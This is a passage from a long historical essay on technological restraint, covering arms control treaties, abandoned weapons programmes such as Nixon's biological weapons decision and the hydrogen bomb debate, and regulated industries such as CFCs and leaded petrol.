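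Hitler was more careful with Britain and reserved for himself any decision to bomb civilians in reprisal. Britain also held back at first. After Germany bombed Rotterdam, Britain began attacking factories and railways in German cities, but its bombers were too inaccurate to spare the people nearby. On 24 August 1940, German crews who had lost their way bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides soon attacked each other's cities deliberately.

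Scharre and Lamberth blame the escalation on accident, miscalculation and anger, and think neither government decided that it would gain by escalating. They are probably right about why restraint ended when it did, but it might not have lasted much longer without the accident. Britain had spent years building long-range bombers because its air force believed that bombing would destroy an enemy's morale.

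Both sets of rules allowed a weapon against some targets but not others, and commanders had to tell them apart at night, under fire or from underwater. Leaders could control gas more easily because they could keep it in depots, and because using it was unmistakably a decision to escalate.

### Whether only useless weapons get banned

The common objection that states ban only weapons they don't want is partly right. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but their owners have kept them because nothing else does the same job. Scharre and Lamberth accept that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective.

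But a weapon can be useful without being particularly effective. Even the threat of gas makes soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their breathing, vision and aim. Expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body, stop a person better than ordinary bullets, which is why police forces use them. Armies have nevertheless mostly kept to the 1899 ban on them, although the United States never joined it and has used them in some hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations.

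The ban on blinding lasers is a more recent example. In the early 1990s, armies seemed likely to soon have lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers. In 1995 states banned lasers designed for that purpose by adding a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Many armies could build such a laser, and blinding an enemy has obvious military value, but by Scharre and Lamberth's account nobody has fielded one.

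Armies gave up little under the protocol on blinding lasers. They did not yet depend on the weapon, and they may still dazzle soldiers temporarily, which has much the same effect in battle. The rule depends on what a laser is designed to do, not on its power or wavelength, so new technology is less likely to make it obsolete. Its main weakness is that lasers built for other purposes can blind people accidentally. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that if this became common in a war, deliberate blinding would soon follow.

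States can therefore give up useful weapons if another weapon does almost the same job or if the enemy's response would cancel the advantage. This refutes the claim that states take every military gain, but it is much weaker evidence that they would give up a weapon that would win a war before the enemy could respond.

### Land mines and cluster munitions

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons originally regulated land mines without banning them. Its 1980 rules required mines near towns to be close to a military target or inside a marked minefield. Many armies ignored this, and by the mid-1990s, according to Scharre and Lamberth, there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. A ban under the convention required consensus, but in 1995 only 14 countries supported one.

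Campaigners and sympathetic governments then bypassed it. In 1996 Canada invited other countries to return with a treaty in 1997, when 122 countries signed a ban on making, storing, transferring or using anti-personnel mines. Members have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but in 2014 the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula.

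Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some fail to explode. In the 1999 war over Kosovo, the United States and Britain dropped about 380,000 of these bomblets. If 5% failed, as the specifications allowed, 19,000 were left for civilians to find. Negotiations known as the Oslo Process produced a ban in 2008. Wan and colleagues credit the result to four features of the negotiations: countries accepted the goal before they began, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes so that no state had a veto, and included civil society groups.

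The definition in the ban on cluster munitions leaves out some weapons that scatter bomblets. Australia, for example, made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. No member had used a banned cluster munition by 2022. Russia and Ukraine, which are not members, have both used them since then.

In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth warned that Russia's neighbours might look at Ukraine and regret having given up mines. The warning proved right when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine ban in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions ban, in March 2025. The mine ban treaty doesn't allow Ukraine to leave while it is at war, but in July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending its obligations.

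The five countries that left the mine ban treaty are only about 3% of its members, but they are five of the six NATO countries that share a land border with Russia. The sixth, Norway, stayed. These six are a better test of whether the ban holds when mines become valuable again, because most members have no hostile army next door and give up little by staying.

The ban restrained these countries for years. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, which it now has to replace. Its decision to leave is hard to call short-termist, since Finland expects the threat from Russia to last. Leaving may mostly harm civilians who walk through minefields after a war, though mines that switch themselves off would reduce that harm.

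### New START and the case that arms control must fail

New START entered into force in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. This left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring system for the first time in decades. The expiry was expected, because the treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021.

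The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control between hostile states must fail, because they arm for the same reasons that stop them from agreeing. He thought that agreements become possible when relations improve, but matter less. Dodge (2026) develops this view in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, arguing that the United States obeys its treaties scrupulously, while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient and use them to hold back American weapons.

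Dodge gives some good examples, including Russia's violations of New START. She is also right that Soviet warheads multiplied after the 1972 agreements, but this shows less than she suggests. SALT I limited launchers, not warheads, and the United States added thousands of warheads in the same decade.

Much of the record fits a moderate version of Gray's argument. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, a study of 22 agreements, found that limits on national forces tended to fail when they involved rival great powers and had no strong outside body to carry them out. Examples include the London naval treaties, the INF Treaty, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which Russia suspended in 2007. The mine ban lost members where the danger of war had grown.

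The stronger version of Gray's argument, that enemies can't restrain themselves when it matters, is wrong about poison gas. Britain and Germany didn't use it against each other in the Second World War, even while they were destroying each other's cities. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I while they supported opposite sides in Vietnam. Relations between the superpowers may have improved by 1972, but Gray's argument can't be tested if every successful agreement is taken as proof that hostility had eased.

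Vaynman proposes a different condition, uncertainty about the other side's intentions. States don't bother to negotiate with an enemy they are sure will cheat, and they may not need a written agreement with a state they are sure is a friend. Political upheaval on the other side makes them less certain in either case, and an enemy may then seem worth testing with an agreement that includes strict monitoring. In 1987 American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really wanted to cooperate, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty that December. On this view, rivals can reach an agreement before they are at peace, as long as each has some reason to doubt its worst assumptions about the other.

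Rivalry with a major power made smaller states less willing to support arms control but had no substantial effect on other major powers, according to a statistical study by Tobias Risse summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control*. Risse argues that major powers shape agreements to suit themselves, so a smaller rival can expect to give up more than it gains. A small state that refuses such an agreement may therefore be considering its long-term interests.

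## Weapons programmes abandoned, refused or hidden

Governments also give up weapons when no treaty requires it, and sometimes keep weapons that a treaty bans. They make these decisions in private, so the evidence comes mostly from declassified papers, sworn testimony and defectors.

### The weapons nobody remembers

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes a survey of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He has counted about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation. The candidates include radiological weapons, weather control, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet computer network. Nobody built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

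Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget unbuilt weapons. Building a weapon leaves factories, budgets and sometimes victims, while rejecting one may leave only a secret file. Suppose governments considered 200 dangerous weapons and built half of them. If historians know about 90 of the 100 they built but only 20 of the 100 they didn't, restraint will appear in 18% of the known cases, although the true rate was 50%.

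Secrecy can also make a hidden programme look like restraint until somebody exposes it. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, a list like Maas's could have mistakenly included Soviet biological weapons. His survey also looked specifically for cases of restraint, so its 160 cases don't show how often restraint happens.

A more common objection is that governments dropped many of these weapons because they cost too much or wouldn't work. Maas accepts that this was true of some, and finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few. Some of his examples are doubtful. He says that risks and treaty commitments led the United States to drop Excalibur, a space weapon proposed in the 1980s, but tests never showed that it would work. AI Impacts lists Excalibur among cases it has not investigated. Maas also includes Project West Ford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into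 orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States put the needles into orbit in 1963 and they worked, but communications satellites soon made them unnecessary.

To tell restraint from failure, AI Impacts tries to record how much value people gave up and what made them resist the technology. For a weapon, several kinds of evidence help:

- Technical advisers may have estimated, before the decision, whether it would work.
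- Engineers may have tested it successfully.
- The armed forces may have fought to keep it, which suggests that they expected it to be useful.
- A rival with similar technology may have built it later.
- The government may have continued to refuse it after it became cheaper or easier to build.

None of these is conclusive. Supporters exaggerate what a weapon can do, and a rival may simply have wasted its money.

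### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, and Army trials in the Pacific in the 1960s indicated that they could be effective over large areas. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial. The accident led Congress to question the biological weapons programme as well as the chemical one.

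Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969, and Henry Kissinger ordered one on 28 May. The president's science advisers recommended ending work on offensive biological weapons, as did Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger. Meselson argued that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, and that a cheap weapon that could kill on a similar scale would mostly help its weaker enemies. The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists the papers he circulated, including one on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which the United States had signed but not ratified.

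Diplomats had their own reasons to want a decision. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises a letter in which Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, told Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy remained unsettled. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to keep a biological option, but Laird did not support them.

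On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He said that such weapons might cause global epidemics and "impair the health of future generations". His speechwriter William Safire recalled that Nixon gave a blunter explanation in private, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Nixon may have meant both, but the private remark shows that he thought he was giving up little.

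Officials soon argued over what the promise covered. The Army could treat toxins, which are poisons that living things make, as chemical weapons, which Nixon had not given up. Meselson circulated a paper on the question in January 1970, and Nixon renounced toxins as well in February. The Army had destroyed its biological stocks by 1973. However, officers at the CIA secretly kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which a Senate investigation revealed in 1975.

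Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons was real restraint, although it required little sacrifice. The weapons seemed to work and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, so technical failure is a poor explanation. The U.S. State Department's historians call the decision unilateral, meaning that Nixon didn't wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. But he still had nuclear weapons, and he hoped to make biological weapons less attractive to countries without a nuclear arsenal.

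The danger remained after the programme stopped, because defensive research continued. In late 2001, the National Security Archive (2001) published declassified papers on Nixon's decision while the United States was dealing with anthrax letters that killed five people. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent the letters.

### The Soviet programme after the ban

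The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. Nixon had already given up America's biological weapons. He expected little from the treaty and called it "that jackass treaty" on a White House recording.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had persuaded Soviet leaders that the country was falling behind in molecular biology and that the field had military uses. His argument also brought money to a science that Stalin's government had badly damaged. Soon after signing, the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak in the 1980s.

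In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found this plausible, but an investigation he led in the early 1990s showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it existed and ordered it to stop. Russia never let foreign inspectors into its military biological laboratories, and the United States still believes that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

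The Soviet programme seriously weakens the claim that Nixon's decision proves restraint spreads. Ken Alibek, another senior official at Biopreparat, later said he had assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped. He changed his mind only when he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. Nixon's decision had been genuine, but without inspections Soviet officials had little reason to believe it.

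Repeated-game theory helps explain why cheating was tempting. A defector revealed the scale of the programme 17 years after the convention was signed. In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to arm, a state that expected its cheating to go unnoticed for that long would need a yearly δ of at least about 0.96 to keep the agreement, so even a fairly patient government might have cheated.

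Patience doesn't explain what the Soviet Union expected to gain. It had thousands of nuclear weapons, so Meselson's argument applied to it as well. It probably continued its biological weapons programme partly because it feared a hidden American one, and partly because of the ambitions of scientists and officials. Having nuclear weapons as a substitute made it easier for the United States to give up biological weapons, but evidently wasn't enough for the Soviet Union to do the same.

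### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

Twenty years before Nixon's decision, President Harry Truman rejected similar advice about the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American officials wanted to respond by developing the Super. In a memorandum reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that one such bomb would obliterate an area of 100 square miles or more.

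The commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, for their opinion. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer in the chair, and heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and the country's highest-ranking officer. All eight opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

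Some of their reasons were practical. Milestone Documents, a collection of historical texts, notes that work on the Super would have taken resources away from atomic bombs, which could already deter the Soviet Union. But six members, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex that went much further. They thought the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", according to the extract in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that at the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer first denied that their opposition had been unqualified and permanent, then conceded that the annex had said the bomb should never be produced and had opposed the whole programme.

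The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used even stronger language, writing that the weapon's practical effect was "almost one of genocide" (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb*, 2014). But their proposal was more conditional. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the bomb. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test, and that its atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if someone broke the pledge. In the terms of the arms control models, they were arguing that a deal could work without inspectors because cheating would be discovered early enough and would bring little advantage.

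Other advisers disagreed. Glenn Seaborg, the absent member, had written that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should refuse to make it. The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb. The Joint Chiefs thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and in January 1950 they called giving it up "foolhardy altruism". Teller and several powerful politicians campaigned for the bomb.

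Truman asked the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. They met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. By one participant's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work would go ahead, explaining that he was responsible for the country's ability to defend itself.

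The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one three years later. Shortly before the American test, Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the Second World War, urged the government to postpone it and seek an agreement to ban such tests, but the government refused.

People still argue over whether Truman was right. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advisers had been basically correct. He thought the United States could have waited without serious danger, because it had many atomic bombs and could have built a hydrogen bomb soon after a Soviet test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have gone ahead anyway and taken American restraint for a trick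 or a sign of weakness.

York and Sakharov could both be right, because York was judging whether restraint would have been safe, while Sakharov was judging whether the Soviet Union would have copied it. Truman seems to have treated these as the same question. Once he knew that the Russians could build the bomb, he concluded that the United States must. That doesn't follow if, as York believed, the United States could safely have come second.

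Truman's government decided to build a terrible weapon over its own experts' objections, but the decision is a poor example of short-termism. Truman and the Joint Chiefs were worried about a Soviet bomb that was still years away, and the scientists who opposed them were worried about the future too. They disagreed mostly about what a rival would do and how much it would matter. Nobody put the proposed pledge to the Soviet government, so we can't tell from the record whether an agreement was possible.

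In both 1950 and 1969, opponents of the new weapon said that the existing arsenal made it unnecessary. The argument failed in 1950, when the Soviet Union had just ended the American nuclear monopoly and the weapon had determined supporters, but succeeded in 1969, when even the Secretary of Defense was willing to give up the programme.

### Destroying the chemical stockpiles

Giving up a weapon that already exists can be expensive. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons under international inspection. Eight countries declared stockpiles, totalling 72,304 metric tonnes of chemical agents. Russia, which had the largest, finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles on 7 July 2023.

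This was 11 years after the final deadline of 2012, which was itself an extension. The United States was late mainly because people living near the sites feared the incinerators and because disposing of old munitions safely was slow, rather than because it wanted to keep the weapons. It spent roughly $40 billion on the disposal.

Gas had proved of little use against an enemy with masks and its own gas, so the great powers were not giving up a decisive weapon when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Still, some of them had planned for decades to use it, and a country that wanted to keep the option could have refused to sign. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

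Members have also broken the convention. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018.

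Less than six months after Russia declared its stockpile destroyed, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Laboratories found a similar poison in the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian soldiers, and the OPCW has confirmed that samples from the front contained a riot-control gas, which the convention forbids in war. Russia denies poisoning either man or using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

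The 72,304 tonnes therefore include only what governments admitted having. They are still strong evidence that states can dispose of a whole class of weapon, because inspectors watched the destruction. The violations show that some governments kept or remade far less than the Cold War arsenals held, but enough for assassinations and for attacks on people who could not retaliate with the same weapons.

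### A nuclear-powered missile, cancelled and revived

Restraint can also end when another country takes up an abandoned idea. In the late 1950s the United States began to develop a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, which would have given it almost unlimited range. The engine ran at full power on the ground in May 1964, but the government cancelled the project that July.

Ballistic missiles had become the better choice because they reached their targets much faster and cost less. The nuclear-powered missile might also have spread radiation over allied countries on its way to the Soviet Union, and nobody had a good answer to what would happen if a test flight went out of control. Some officials thought it would provoke the Soviet Union into building one too. Verfassungsblog's essay attributes the end of such missiles to risks and treaty commitments, but no treaty banned this one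 in 1964. Risk was only part of the reason it was abandoned, and might not have been enough without ballistic missiles as an alternative.

President Vladimir Putin announced a Russian version, the Burevestnik, in March 2018. Liang and Karamitsu (2025) report in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* that he justified it by citing American missile defences and the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited such defences. A missile that can fly around defences is more attractive to a country that fears its ballistic missiles may not get through.

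The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reports that Russia had carried out at least 13 tests of the missile by 2019, of which Western analysts considered only two even partly successful. Nasha Niva (2026), a Belarusian news outlet, cites American intelligence estimates that all 13 failed. In August 2019 an explosion that experts link to the missile killed five nuclear specialists, and two more people reportedly died later. Nasha Niva reports that the explosion happened while a crew was recovering a missile from the sea.

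The missile's first reported long flight took place on 21 October 2025. Five days later the chief of Russia's General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, said it had covered 14,000 km in about 15 hours. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* notes that Norway confirmed a launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Russia released no footage of the flight, and the distance is its own figure. Putin said testing was complete, but in May 2026 he said development was still in its final stages. That August, aircraft and ships gathered around Novaya Zemlya as they had before earlier tests, and The Barents Observer reported restrictions on flights near the launch area. No further flight had become public by early December 2026.

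The revival suggests that the Americans did not cancel their missile simply because it was impossible. *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (Brumfiel and Jin, 2026) quotes an analyst who calls the Russian weapon "almost certainly a terrible idea" but not an impossible one. It may still not be worth building. Russia's figures imply an average speed of about 930 km an hour, roughly that of an airliner, whereas a ballistic missile can cover the same distance in well under an hour. In The Moscow Times' *What We Know About Russia's Latest Test of the Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* (2025), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis says that NATO aircraft could intercept the Russian missile and that it gives neither side a real advantage.

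If Lewis is right, the United States lost nothing by its decision, and several people have died during Russia's years of work on a weapon of little use. The Burevestnik would then be weak evidence that every useful weapon gets built. The case does show that a government may build a weapon sixty years after another sensibly rejected it.

### Interceptors in orbit

The defences that Putin complained about have a similar history. The ABM Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based in space. President Ronald Reagan's government still studied them, and by 1990 the leading American plan was Brilliant Pebbles, which would have put thousands of small interceptors into orbit. President Bill Clinton's administration cancelled it in 1993. The Soviet Union had collapsed, the plan was expensive, and deploying it would have broken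 the treaty, so it is hard to say how much of the decision was restraint.

Each of those obstacles has since weakened. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and its rivals now have more and better missiles. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a national missile defence, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. The Space Force awarded the first contracts for prototypes that November.

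Launches have also become much cheaper. In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to stop one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years. At older launch prices, it would have cost between $264 billion and $831 billion. Bostrom described this process, in which general progress makes a neglected technology easier to obtain. A government that declines a weapon only because of its price has to reconsider each time the price falls.

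The interceptors are not yet in orbit, and a system that size could not stop a large Russian attack. But Russia has to plan for what the United States might add later, and Putin was already using American defences to justify new weapons in 2018. No treaty in force would prevent either country from going further. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not interceptors without nuclear warheads, and no treaty covers nuclear-powered missiles now that New START has expired.

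## Profitable technologies that were banned or held back

While working for General Motors in the 1920s, the engineer Thomas Midgley helped to develop two products that did enormous harm: tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stops engines from knocking, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases that made refrigerators safer. Both made money for decades and had powerful defenders. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses 22 years after scientists first warned about them, but some drivers could still buy leaded petrol almost a century after the first warnings.

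### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

CFCs aren't flammable or poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight would release their chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which absorbs the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. Because the reactions release the chlorine again, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

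The chemical industry attacked the theory. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, argued that nobody had measured any ozone loss, but in 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, but other uses kept growing. Around 1980 DuPont cut back its research on substitutes. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal.

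In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The next year DuPont said it could have substitutes for CFCs ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s.

Even in early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

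DuPont had little to lose from a ban on CFCs, since they brought in only about 2% of its revenue and a ban would apply to its rivals too. Critics have suggested that it simply wanted to sell its new substitutes. But it had to build expensive new plants, and many customers switched to things it didn't sell, such as soap and water for cleaning circuit boards. The timing suggests that evidence and regulation both mattered. DuPont kept polluting with C8, where it faced no public scientific panel or treaty.

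The US government had good reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and cost it $21 billion. Acting alone would still have been worth about $1.4 trillion. The benefits would come late and go largely to people not yet born, so a government that cared only about the next election might have ignored them. But supporting the protocol didn't take extraordinary patience, because it would have been worthwhile even if officials had counted only 1% of the benefits.

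The protocol also made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members. Later, they also had to stop selling CFCs to non-members and stop importing refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from them. Suppose a country saves $10 million a year by staying out but loses $3 million a year in trade with each trading partner that joins. If three partners join, it loses $9 million and is still better off staying out. If a fourth joins, it would lose $12 million, so it does better to join too, which makes staying out more expensive for the remaining countries.

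China and India wanted cheap refrigerators for their growing populations, and penalties alone did not persuade them to join the treaty. In 1990 rich countries agreed to create a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members also tightened the limits, requiring rich countries to stop making CFCs by 1996 and all others by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

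### The ozone layer's recovery and the illegal CFC-11

The protocol's Ozone Secretariat reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. That month they agreed on a $695 million budget for the fund for 2027–2029, almost half of it unspent money from earlier years.

The size of the ozone hole still varies with the weather. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole among the smallest in recent decades. The US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), ranks the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring and attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. It could have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as in 2000.

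The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades or longer. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), written by an international panel, estimated that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

In 2018 scientists discovered that someone was violating the ban on CFC-11. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, although countries had reported no production since 2010 for uses that release the gas. Researchers used weather data and measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace the gas to eastern China. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* puts the increase there at about 7,000 tonnes a year. Manufacturers had probably used the gas to make insulation foam.

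Park, Western and colleagues (2021) found in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that the region's CFC-11 emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level by 2019. According to simulations in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, ten years of the illegal production would have delayed the end of the ozone hole by a few years.

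Companies had broken a worldwide ban to make cheaper foam, which fits the view that people always take the quick profit. But the extra emissions were only about 4% of annual global emissions in the late 1980s, and scientists detected them without entering any factories. In the arms control models, deals fail when the necessary inspections would expose military secrets. Air sampling can detect cheating while revealing very little else. It does have gaps. The 2022 assessment could not establish whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped, and in November 2026 the protocol's members failed to agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

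A legal exemption may now do more damage than the cheating did. The protocol lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as ingredients for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Instead, the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 3.6% leaks, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

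The hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that replaced many CFCs hardly affect ozone, but some are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed to cut HFCs as well.

### Leaded petrol

General Motors began selling tetraethyl lead in 1923. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Sales stopped the next year while the US Surgeon General investigated. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. A government committee spent seven months on the question, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. Sales resumed in 1926, and for about forty years the industry paid for most of the research.

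General Motors knew that alcohol, like tetraethyl lead, prevented engine knocking. But it could patent the use of tetraethyl lead as a fuel additive, whereas anyone could make alcohol.

Leaded petrol began to lose its market partly because of American rules against smog. Carmakers fitted catalytic converters in the 1970s to meet these rules, and lead ruins the converters, so petrol stations had to sell unleaded fuel. Evidence that lead harms children's brains then brought tighter limits. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency calculated that removing most of the remaining lead would bring benefits more than ten times the cost. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, but many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

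Leaded petrol should have been easier to ban than CFCs. Lead from exhaust mostly harms people nearby, so a country can ban it alone and get nearly all the benefit, whereas no country could protect the ozone layer by itself. The need for international cooperation therefore can't explain why lead took so much longer. More likely reasons are that the harm was hard to see, and that the sellers controlled most of the research and had no equally profitable substitute.

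Leaded petrol is one of the best cases for the view that people take the profit and ignore the harm. But much of the harm fell on children, who had no say, so it was largely an externality. Countries also varied far too much in how quickly they responded for human nature to explain the difference. Japan had removed lead from almost all its petrol by the early 1980s, about forty years before Algeria did.

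### Nuclear power, geoengineering and infecting volunteers

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a set of three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, covers technologies that people held back but that might have done a great deal of good, including nuclear power. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, while Italy had closed all of its reactors by 1990. The United States kept its reactors but built very few new ones after the 1970s. US reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger mainly blames safety rules, which sometimes changed during construction.

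He assumes that under different rules, nuclear electricity could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. Switching a fifth of American electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. But gas has already replaced much of America's coal. Replacing gas with nuclear would save about 2,000 lives and hardly any money. The estimate also relies on South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter of American ones, and the two countries differ in more than their safety rules.

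The evidence from Germany is firmer because Germany closed reactors that were already running. AI Impacts cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha of the closure of about half of them. The study estimated that replacing their electricity cost an extra $1.6 billion a year, did $1.8 billion a year of damage to the climate and caused 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. It put the benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, at about $0.2 billion a year. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023.

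Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, usually by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Before 2006 the subject was close to taboo, and scientists published only one or two papers on it a year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, called for research, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

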